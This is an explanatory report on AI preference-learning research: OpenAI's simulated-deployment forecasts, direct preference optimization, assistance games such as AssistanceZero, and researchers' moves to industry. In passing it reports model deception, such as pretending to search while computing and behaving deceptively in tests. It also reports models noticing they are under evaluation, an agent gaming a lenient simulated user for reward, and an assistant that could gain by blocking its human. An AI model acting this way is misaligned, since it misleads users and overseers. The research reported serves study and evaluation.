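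The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million conversations. In 12 of the 13 cases where a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, they correctly predicted the direction of the change. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as it was with the previous model. One dishonest behavior, using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was 21 times more common than forecast.

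The method does address a problem in the 2024 experiment, in which standard tests missed harm aimed at a few users. A random sample of 100,000 real conversations would include about 2,000 from a group that made up 2 per cent of them. The checking model would still have to recognise the harm, and in 2024 such models often missed subtle steering. The new paper presents the method as a way to cover more situations and keep models from noticing that they are being tested, and does not mention vulnerable users. GPT-5.2 classified about 5 per cent of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests.

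Two of the 20 categories, encouraging delusional beliefs and emotional reliance, are close to Carroll's earlier subject. Emotional reliance covers manipulation and harmful dependence on the chatbot. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast about 11 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies and later found 32. Most of the other categories are kinds of deception or forbidden content, and none covers changes in what users want.

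The method could not easily measure such a change, because it keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed and generates one new reply, without the user's response to it. In the terms of the 2024 model, it records the machine's action but not the next θ. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials.

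Carroll's public work at OpenAI therefore seems to have moved from preference change to deception and monitoring. The evidence is only one paper and a short profile, so he may have other projects. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was researching emotional reliance, so colleagues may study related questions. The change of subject began before he left Berkeley. In the 2024 experiment, he and his co-authors measured the model's behaviour rather than changes in anyone's preferences. They called the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploited users' existing weaknesses, and they reserved the term "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people.

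Moving to OpenAI gave Carroll a way to influence practice that he had lacked at Berkeley. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has already used results from the method, which he helped develop there, in decisions about releasing models. The report concerns this method, not his university work on changing preferences.

### The question in universities

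Carroll, the most visible student working on changing preferences at Berkeley, has left, and Dragan, one of his two advisers, is on leave at Google DeepMind. Nine months after taking that job, she contributed only high-level feedback to the 2024 experiment, mainly on how to present the results. Russell remains at Berkeley. Davis Foote and Anand Siththaranjan, who co-wrote the theoretical paper, were also there in 2024, and either could have continued the work.

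Some of the research was always done elsewhere. Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern published a paper in 2022 on how preferences change under personalised recommendations, and philosophers such as Richard Pettigrew have written about how to make choices for a self that will change. Adhyyan Narang, who ran the sycophancy and toxicity tests in the 2024 experiment, was at the University of Washington.

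Hadfield-Menell is particularly well placed to continue research on changing preferences because he is now a professor at MIT and can take on doctoral students of his own. In 2022 he worked with Carroll, Russell and Dragan on estimating how recommender systems shift people's preferences and on penalising the systems for doing so. That same year he and three other researchers proposed psychology-based models of how preferences change. Both papers came out before ChatGPT, so they are not evidence that he still works on the question.

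## Stanford: direct preference optimization and a part-time post at Google DeepMind

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used Carroll's university research on changing preferences to train its models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which three Stanford doctoral students published in May 2023, spread much faster. It trains a language model on human comparisons and needs less computing power than earlier methods. By July 2024 Meta was using it for its Llama models, although no public record shows that any of the three students worked there at the time. All three later took jobs at AI companies. Dorsa Sadigh, who had worked on preference learning since her Berkeley doctorate, instead kept her Stanford professorship and added a visiting post at Google DeepMind.

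### A reward model inside the language model

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, because the language model must keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a developer can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

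That objective rewards good answers and penalises drift from the starting model:

score = average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is how likely the starting model was to give an answer, and the new probability is how likely the trained model is to give it. β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model.

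Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt. It starts out giving answer A 25 per cent of the time and answer B 75 per cent of the time. A has a reward of 2, B has a reward of 1, and β is 1. Leaving the model alone scores 1.25. Always giving A earns the full reward of 2 but costs 1.39 in drift, for a score of 0.61. The best policy is somewhere in between, and a formula gives it exactly:

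new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, 0.25 × exp(2) is 1.85 and 0.75 × exp(1) is 2.04, so Z is 3.89. The best policy gives A 47.5 per cent of the time and scores 1.36. If β were 0.5, the penalty for drifting would be half as large, and the best policy would give A 71 per cent of the time.

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert explains why no other policy can score higher than the one in the formula. A policy's score equals a fixed number minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the one in the formula. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

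The formula was not new. Rafailov and Mitchell had written a 2021 paper, listed in *Rafael Rafailov*, on a closely related technique called "advantage weighting", which weights each recorded action by an exponential of how much better than expected it turned out. Sharma also came from reinforcement learning. Six months before the DPO paper, he discussed on a podcast how robots could learn without human intervention (Imbue, *Archit Sharma, Stanford*, 2022).

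For a real language model, nobody can calculate Z, because that would mean adding up every answer the model could possibly write. The students got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

In the example, the log-ratio for A is log(0.475 / 0.25), or 0.64. For B it is log(0.525 / 0.75), or −0.36. Adding log Z, which is 1.36, to each log-ratio gives back the original rewards of 2 and 1.

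The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels. The difference between 0.64 and −0.36 is 1, which gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A, the same as with the original rewards. A language model and its starting version can therefore together serve as a reward model, without a separate network.

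Training can now adjust the language model directly so that it predicts people's choices. For each comparison, the loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a person prefers A. Before training, the model has not changed, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted chance of that choice is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. Training makes A more likely and B less likely. Once the model gives A 47.5 per cent of the time, the loss falls to 0.31. If the model instead gave A only 10 per cent of the time, the predicted chance would be 25 per cent and the loss would be 1.39.

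Training also makes larger corrections where the model is more wrong. The correction has a weight of 0.75 when A has fallen to 10 per cent, 0.5 at the start and 0.27 when A is at 47.5 per cent. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

If 73 in 100 people prefer A, DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives A 47.5 per cent of the time, which is exactly the policy RLHF targets. But if the data contain only one comparison, in which the rater preferred A, every further shift towards A lowers the loss. This is a practical concern because most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT had a single rater. Identity preference optimization, one of DPO's many variants, is meant to limit this overfitting by targeting a fixed gap between the two log-ratios.

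### Tests and weaknesses

Rafailov and colleagues first trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure success exactly. Over 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO achieved higher reward for any given amount of drift from the starting model than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

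They then trained a six-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. Human judges who compared summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. These judges agreed with one another only 65 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often, so it was a reasonable substitute for another person. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 per cent of the time.

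The third test used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations and compared DPO with a weaker baseline. The researchers could not get a PPO model trained elsewhere to outperform a base model with no preference training, so as a rough substitute they sampled 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well or better with a small fraction of the computation per answer. These results show that DPO could compete with RLHF on small models, but leave open whether it could on the largest ones.

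Wider use revealed a flaw in the method. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can widen the gap while making both less likely. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 20, 20 and 60 per cent, and people prefer A to B. If training moves these to 10, 1 and 89 per cent, the predicted chance of preferring A rises from 50 to 91 per cent with β at 1. Yet the model now gives A half as often, and the probability lost by A and B has gone to C, which nobody rated. Lambert shows a real run with a one-billion-parameter model in which the preferred answers became less likely as the gap grew.

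Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling the model's latest answers, so it can catch mistakes that were not in the original data.

### How developers used the method, and what replaced it

According to Lambert, DPO appeared when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and they did not find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023. In the abstract for a talk at MIT, Mitchell credits the method with helping to produce two open chat models, Hugging Face's Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu. *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the DPO paper as work a group could do without enormous computing resources. Universities had little chance of copying InstructGPT at full scale, but they could still change how others trained similar models.

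The clearest evidence that a frontier developer used DPO comes from Meta. Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* how the company trained Llama 3, released in July 2024. In each of six rounds, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best. It trained Llama 3 to imitate those answers, then applied DPO. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers and did no reinforcement learning on fresh ones.

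Meta's reuse of this university idea is documented, and it did not have to hire the inventors because the paper was public and the loss takes about four lines of code. The same survey describes the recipes of closed developers only as many stages of RLHF. Mitchell's move to OpenAI and Sharma's to Google DeepMind are therefore not evidence that either company trains its main models with DPO.

By 2025 the main focus of post-training had returned to reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. These checks require no human comparisons or model of people's preferences, but they work only where a computer can verify the answer. DPO became one of several training stages. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3, released in late 2025, first by imitation, then with DPO,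 and then by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

In 2026 several developers adopted another method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They train specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then have one general model write its own answers. At each word, training moves the general model towards what the relevant specialist would have written. Xiaomi introduced the method in January with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek and Nvidia later used it with more than ten specialists each. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says the latest GPT models use it too.

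DPO still has uses. Geng and Lambert (2026, *Research in the Wild*) report an experiment in which a model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 76.0 to 46.4 per cent after it imitated answers from weaker models. DPO on pairs of weak answers, one better than the other, raised the score to 81.5 per cent. A model can evidently learn something from the difference between two weak answers that it could not learn from either alone.

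But the economics that made DPO attractive have changed. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent by late 2026. He thinks complete post-training at the frontier is becoming inaccessible, as initial training was by 2023. A few doctoral students could still invent a method as useful as DPO, but would find it harder to test against the best current recipes.

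### Where the three students went

The three student authors contributed equally to the paper and worked with Chelsea Finn, whose Stanford laboratory, IRIS, specialises in robot learning. In June 2026, IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* page listed Eric Mitchell as a research scientist at OpenAI, Archit Sharma as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Rafael Rafailov as a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Rafailov's entry may already be out of date, and his own website can't be used to check it because it still describes him as a doctoral student and its latest news is from January 2022.

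The dates of the moves are approximate. Mitchell was a final-year student when he gave his talk at MIT, and the bibliographic page *Eric Mitchell* lists the 2024 system card for OpenAI's o1 among his papers. He had therefore probably joined OpenAI by the end of that year, within about two years of publishing DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. A system card reports how a company tested a model before release, but a credit on one does not show that someone works on safety. o1 was an early example of the large-scale reinforcement learning that made DPO less central to post-training.

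The only precise date for Sharma's start at Google DeepMind, September 2024, comes from Stackforce's *Archit S*, an unofficial career profile that abbreviates the surname but matches his history. Sharma had already worked at Google, as a resident at Google Brain before his doctorate. He returned to Stanford in 2025 to give a guest lecture on preference optimization, according to the lecture notes *RL for LLMs* (2026).

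Both men still publish with Finn. dblp's page for Archit Sharma lists two 2026 papers with Sharma, Mitchell and Finn among the co-authors, but the papers first appeared in 2024 and February 2025, so much of the work probably dates from around the time the two men left Stanford. The later paper is about adapting a language model to an individual user from a few preferences, which is a way to avoid averaging over people who disagree.

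### Choosing which comparison to show

DPO starts with comparisons already collected, while Sadigh's early research was about choosing which comparisons to collect. That choice is important when one person is teaching a robot and will lose patience after a few dozen answers.

A robot that fetches coffee might think it equally likely that its owner mainly wants speed or mainly wants no spills. It could show the owner a fast, messy trip and a slow, careful one. An owner who wants speed would choose the fast trip 90 per cent of the time, and one who wants no spills would choose it 10 per cent of the time. If the owner picks the fast trip, the robot's belief that speed matters most rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

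The robot could also show two equally fast and tidy trips, one passing to the left of a table and the other to the right. Either kind of owner would choose at random, so the answer would leave the robot's belief at 50 per cent. The robot cannot predict the answer to either question beforehand, but only the comparison between speed and care is worth making, because the two kinds of owner would answer it differently.

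When there are many candidate rewards, a good question divides them evenly. If the person answering never makes a mistake, ten questions that each eliminate half the candidates are enough to identify the right one among 1,000. Testing one candidate at a time could take hundreds of questions. In their 2017 paper on active preference-based learning, Sadigh and colleagues therefore scored each question by the smaller of the amounts its two answers would rule out. A question that would eliminate 90 per cent of the possibilities if the person chose A but only 1 per cent if the person chose B got a low score.

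Sadigh's laboratory has also worked on the problem DPO addresses. Hejna, one of Sadigh's doctoral students, wrote *Contrastive Preference Learning* with Rafailov, Finn, Sadigh and others (listed in *Joey Hejna*). The paper extends methods that learn from comparisons without reinforcement learning to tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. The two Stanford groups were therefore exchanging ideas about preferences while the DPO authors were still students.

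### From comparisons to language models and robot data

Asking good questions reduces the number a person has to answer. Language models offered a way to reduce it further, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), which Sadigh co-wrote, Kwon, Xie and colleagues had users describe the behaviour they wanted or give a few examples. GPT-3 then judged whether a program in training had behaved that way, and its answer was used as the reward.

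*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to translate an instruction into a reward function, and a separate planner to find movements that scored well on it. Sadigh also co-authored this paper, with researchers from Google DeepMind.

Both methods save the person effort, but they change what the machine learns. Comparisons can reveal that this owner cares more about speed than spills, whereas a language model can only guess what people usually mean by such an instruction. A language model that writes a reward can also leave out something that matters, as human designers have.

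More recently, the laboratory has worked on large robot models, which learn from recordings of many robots doing many tasks. Octo, an open model of this kind, has Hejna and Sadigh among its authors. In *Siddharth Karamcheti*, Karamcheti lists OpenVLA, a 2024 robot model that takes in images and instructions, with Sadigh, Finn and Rafailov among its authors. In both projects, the robot learns mainly by imitating demonstrations, which show what people want without anyone having to infer a reward.

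ReMix, a 2024 method by Hejna, Sadigh and three colleagues, sets how much each part of a robot dataset counts during training, with the aim of getting the best result on whichever kind of task the model handles worst. According to the abstract in Stanford HAI's *Dorsa Sadigh*, models trained with its weights did over 40 per cent better on average than models trained with equal weights, and over 20 per cent better than models trained with weights chosen by people. Here the researchers improved the robot by overriding human judgement about the data rather than by learning a person's preferences.

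Preference learning no longer looks like the laboratory's main work. Hejna, by then in the final year of the doctorate, mostly lists papers on robot data, though others in the group may have kept working on preferences. Stanford HAI still describes Sadigh's aim as building agents that "can learn from humans and interact with them", which covers learning from demonstrations as well as from comparisons.

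### What a visiting post preserves and what it may change

The terms of Sadigh's post at Google DeepMind are unclear. LLMpeople's *Dorsa Sadigh*, an entry in an unofficial directory last reviewed in March 2026, lists her as an associate professor at Stanford and a visiting faculty researcher at Google DeepMind. It also credits her on the report for Gemini Robotics, the company's family of robot models. Stanford HAI lists only the Stanford post. Neither profile gives the visiting post's start date or hours. "Part-time" is therefore an inference from her title and continuing professorship, though these fit a part-time post better than a full-time leave like the one Dragan took from Berkeley.

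Sadigh has continued to supervise students and publish openly since she began working with Google DeepMind. She advised Hejna into the final year of the doctorate, and the OpenVLA team released its model and code publicly. Outsiders cannot inspect Gemini Robotics in the same way. A professor with both posts can work on open and closed models at the same time, which keeps some of the research available to other universities.

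In *Chelsea Finn*, Finn lists a research post at Google from 2018 to 2024 alongside the Stanford job that began in 2019. Finn then co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence while remaining at Stanford. The DPO paper came out during the Google years, and Google's competitors could use its method for free. In that case at least, a second job at a company did not prevent a professor's students from publishing valuable work.

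The post's effect on Sadigh's choice of topics is harder to separate from the direction of the whole field. Her turn towards large robot models suits Google DeepMind, which builds them, but researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere did the same, and several of them wrote Octo with her. Researchers can also depend on company models without holding a company post. The reward experiments with GPT-3 relied on a model that OpenAI owned and could change or withdraw, and any university group using it would have had the same problem.

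A company connection may matter more for where students go. Hejna was a student researcher in Google DeepMind's robotics group and an intern at Physical Intelligence. The IRIS list gives jobs for thirteen of its fourteen former doctoral students, all at companies or corporate research institutes. Four are at Google or Google DeepMind and one is at OpenAI. One of the laboratory's two former postdocs is a professor.

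This is a more complete shift to industry than in CHAI's list, where three of fifteen former doctoral students became professors. Finn's second job could have contributed through her contacts and example. Demand for people who can train robots could also have contributed, and it would have drawn graduates from any good robotics laboratory. Some people on the Stanford list moved towards universities. Five of the six former master's students went on to doctorates, as did five former undergraduates, one of them after working at Anthropic.

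## The researchers who stayed, and the state of assistance games in universities

Sadigh took a company post without giving up her university one. Other researchers who built the field still work mainly in universities, and research on assistance games has mostly continued there despite company hiring. In 2025 a Berkeley team trained an assistant that real people found helpful, and two university groups published new theory in July 2026. Assistance games also had serious difficulties long before the hiring wave, and these explain their small following at least as well as the departures do.

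### Stuart Russell's research and policy work

Russell is still a professor at Berkeley. He co-wrote the 2025 paper and one of the two 2026 papers. In a November interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he again proposed AI systems that stay uncertain about their goals, the principle on which he founded CHAI. He added that a system that lacks information should put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's.

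Much of the interview was about policy. Russell warned that people could strip the safeguards from freely downloadable models and use them to make biological weapons, and he suggested building an unremovable lock into computer chips. He is also president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is its interim executive director, according to a summary of one of the association's webinars on the website Stellar Moments. Russell said he attended an AI summit in India in February 2026 because "it really helps if each of the governments understand this issue" (The Jakarta Post, *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert*, 2026).

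Russell may have become less hopeful about the technical problem. That autumn OpenAI dropped a planned model that had behaved deceptively in tests, and The Information published Russell's comments under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. But the headline may overstate his view, since he was still recommending uncertainty about goals in the November interview.

Reward learning is now one subject among several in Russell's group. CHAI lists five research fellows who work with him, and only Khanh Nguyen's profile centres on learning from people. Nguyen trains agents to learn from comments in ordinary language and to ask questions when they are unsure. The others study topics such as how models handle unfamiliar inputs and how to regulate advanced agents. CHAI can still hire, though on short terms. In January 2026 UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a one-year research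 post there at $124,200 to $156,000, with any extension depending partly on funding.

### AssistanceZero

The strongest recent university result on assistance games is AssistanceZero. Earlier studies had fewer than twenty possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human player knows which house to build, and an assistant must help without seeing the plan.

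The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), and a player has more than 20,000 possible actions. There are about 10^400 possible houses, so no program could consider them one at a time. The human and the assistant share a score, which rises by 1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and falls by 1 for each mistake.

Under this score, whether the assistant should act depends on its confidence. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance that a location should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points on average. At 40 per cent, the same action is worth −0.2 points, so it is better to watch the human for longer. The assistant can dig a foundation with very little information about the house, but it needs much more to add decorations.

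The researchers first tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. A simulated human working alone completed 70.8 per cent of the house with 200 actions. With a PPO assistant, the simulated human completed 71.6 per cent with 203 actions, and the assistant built none of it. Early in training, almost every block the assistant places is wrong, so it learns to build little or nothing. After much tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7 per cent of the house. The researchers had rewarded that version only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from working and doing the work itself.

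AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible sequences of moves from the current position and favours those that end well. The search needs the result and value of each move, but the Minecraft assistant has neither, because both depend on a house it has not seen.

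Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each block type at each location and predict the human's next action. Like AlphaZero's network, it also proposes actions and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. In each simulated sequence, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions and scores both against the predicted house. Training then moves the network's proposals towards the actions the search selected, and its predictions towards the real house and the human's real actions.

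With this assistant, the simulated human completed 79.8 per cent of the house in only 158 actions, and the assistant built 27 per cent of it.

The simulated human also had to resemble real players, and the team compared eight versions. Two assumed that people act almost optimally. Both predicted players' next actions very badly, and they finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42 per cent. Three others imitated recordings of five people over 18 sessions. They predicted single actions well, but their small errors built up, and the most accurate finished only 17 per cent in five minutes. The last three combined imitation with search, and the version the team chose reached 44 per cent. Assistants trained with these combined models generally worked best with the other simulated humans, and those trained with near-optimal humans worked worst.

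The team then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, as language models are in the first stage of RLHF. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The researchers did not test full RLHF, because a rater could hardly judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. They therefore showed an advantage over imitation, but not over full RLHF, which they hope to replace.

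Finally, sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were alone, with each of the two assistants and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

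The study is small, but it tests the central claim on real people, which the 2016 paper did not. Its main limitation is that every participant had one exact, unchanging goal, a house that the game displayed as a transparent blueprint. People who ask for help with an essay or a career seldom have a goal that exact or fixed.

Researchers who moved to companies have kept contributing to assistance games, including to this work. Dragan, by then at Google DeepMind, is the last author, and Micah Carroll played the expert human. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a list of recent research, includes five papers on the subject. Dragan or Scott Emmons, who also went to Google DeepMind, co-wrote four of them.

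### Are assistance games too hard to compute?

Assistance games remained a small research area between 2016 and 2022. The difficulty of computing a good strategy, which Chan encountered in his own early work, is a better explanation for this than researchers' departures, which cannot account for it because most of them happened later.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of this difficulty is unavoidable. Russell and his four co-authors are all at Berkeley. In their version of the game, a person and an assistant play many rounds, each with one action and one response.

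A joint strategy has two rules, one that turns wishes into human actions and one that turns those actions into responses. Ten wishes, five human actions and five responses allow 5^10 × 5^5 joint strategies, or about 30 billion. The researchers nevertheless found learning methods that run in a reasonable time and, over many rounds, guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best strategy's score. These are the first efficient methods with any such guarantee for repeated assistance games.

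They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a share larger than 63 per cent in every game unless RP equals NP, which would mean that fast randomised programs could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. So 63 per cent is very probably the best guarantee an efficient method can give, though a method may do much better in a particular game.

Learning can also be slow. The average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes only four times as many.

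The guarantee needs conditions that real users would rarely meet. The person has to follow a particular learning procedure, and the assistant has to see the score after every round. The person's wishes may change from one round to the next, but not in response to what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the wishes do respond to earlier rounds, as Bob's did to conspiracy theories in Carroll's example, there are fundamental limits on what anyone can learn.

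Better algorithms also do not remove Shah's doubt that training would make a network uncertain in the right way. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, it did just as well, completing 80.2 per cent of the house. Running the finished assistant takes less computation because it does not need to calculate the value of its options as it works, but its caution then depends on what the network happened to learn in training.

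### Does the assistant need a correct model of people?

An assistant that misreads people will serve them badly, however well it plans. Jaime Fernández Fisac worked on this problem as a student at Berkeley and still works on it as a professor at Princeton. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second.

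Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. The person puts a block at the side. Under standard inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would also do this half the time. The probability of the first shape therefore rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or only 33 per cent, and the robot completes the second shape. A block on top would have made the second shape even more probable, so the person had no way of getting the first.

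In Lazarski and Fisac's method, the robot is designed to interpret people's actions as attempts to be understood. Suppose a person is building one of two shapes from blocks. Someone who wanted the second shape would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives the best possible joint strategy in games where both players can independently work out which action stands for which goal. They accept that assistance games are intractable in general, and tested their method on a simple block-building task.

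Critics object that people may not be trying to signal anything. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the second shape and choose carelessly between the side and the top. The standard robot always builds the second shape, so it satisfies 80 per cent. The robot that looks for signals would satisfy everyone if everyone signalled, but here it satisfies only the 20 per cent who want the first shape and half of the rest, or 60 per cent in all.

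Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the result. The example supports their claim about control, since people who want the first shape can now get it. It also shows that this control can reduce accuracy until people learn how the robot interprets their actions.

The same problem arises with language models. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing RLHF with an assistance game played in conversation. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then benefit from asking useful questions but not from fooling the user. Laidlaw and colleagues did not build this system, but other researchers have since trained language models in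 similar ways.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes one such experiment, which trained an agent to draw information out of a simulated user. The simulated user responded to any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal, so the agent soon learned to keep asking whether there was anything else the user would like to add. This earned high rewards in training but failed on tasks that called for precise questions, so the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user.

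*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports an audit for this kind of cheating. The researchers told their simulated user to give one detail at a time and only when asked, then checked 667 of its answers to an assistant trained with a patient user. It revealed two or more hidden details in 31 per cent of them. But the assistant had asked for nearly all the details it received, 18 per cent of them specifically and 81 per cent by topic. Both papers suggest that language models can learn to ask useful questions. They also suggest, as the Minecraft team had found, that the simulated user needs as much care as the assistant.

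### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

A deeper objection is that people may not have a reward function for the assistant to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this doubt, which is different from being unsure which reward function a person has. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. Someone torn between a job abroad and an ailing parent at home may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so the assistant could not discover one by asking questions.

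The paper also objects that assistance games turn a description of how people behave into a standard for how machines should behave. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences represent human values poorly and that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects. This criticism comes from within the field. Zhi-Xuan has published research on small assistance games, and Carroll is a co-author of *Beyond Preferences*.

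*Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT, makes a more practical version of the objection. It argues that people often turn to AI before they have fully formed their goals, so an assistant that treats their request as complete can seem useful while giving them something they don't need. Clarifying questions help a user who has left something out, but they help less if the user hasn't yet decided what they want.

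Defenders can answer part of this criticism. In the framework Laidlaw and colleagues use, the hidden information can be anything that defines the shared task, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. An assistant can look for this information without assuming that its user has assigned a numerical value to everything in life. *The Specification Trap* concedes that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches and produce systems that defer to correction instead of pursuing a fixed target.

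These answers work well for bounded tasks such as building a house or fixing a program, but are much weaker for an assistant that advises people on how to live or must choose between people. Russell proposes putting humanity first when information is lacking, which specifies whose interests should count but not how to weigh the conflicting interests of billions of people.

### Hadfield-Menell's group and Stephen Casper's refusal

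Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the original assistance-game paper, leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. His interests there have included reward learning as companies practise it, and in 2023 he, his student Stephen Casper and about thirty co-authors published a survey of the flaws of RLHF. The group also works on other subjects. Casper was working on technical AI governance as a doctoral student there in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). His career suggests that a group can stay in a university while its members' interests move away from reward learning.

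Casper is now an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, where he works on safeguards and governance, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*. In May 2026 he said on social media that he would never work for a large technology company. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that a friend who works on Capitol Hill had prompted the statement by claiming that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with ties to industry.

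Casper also told Tiku that just knowing companies are hiring can narrow what academics study and which policies they recommend. Speaking from his old office at MIT, he said most people on that floor had "some potential idea in their mind" of working for Anthropic one day. If he is right, counting departures understates the companies' influence. A student who expects to apply to a frontier developer has a reason to study language models rather than assistance games, so the subject would shrink even if no one left it. To outsiders, it would look much as if the subject had declined for intellectual reasons.

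Casper knew the people he was describing, but he was giving his own impression, and Tiku's article gives no example of a project that someone avoided. Casper also accepts that independence has limits. With federal science funding uncertain, he would consider money from Anthropic or another AI company if it came through a third party.

Biyik, Bobu and Bajcsy took faculty posts, which kept expertise in reward learning for robots in universities, although a post alone does not show that reward learning is still someone's main subject. According to CHAI's profile of Biyik, he is interested in getting robots to learn actively from many forms of human feedback, which is close to Sadigh's early work on choosing good questions.

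### Brian Christian's move to CHAI

Brian Christian, who wrote the popular book *The Alignment Problem* (2020), became a research fellow at CHAI in 2026, according to his website, which does not say whether the post is full-time. He had been an affiliate of the centre since 2020. He had spent 2023 to 2026 on a doctorate at Oxford, as the University of Oxford's *Brian Christian* confirms, so his appointment is not a case of a researcher leaving a frontier developer for a university.

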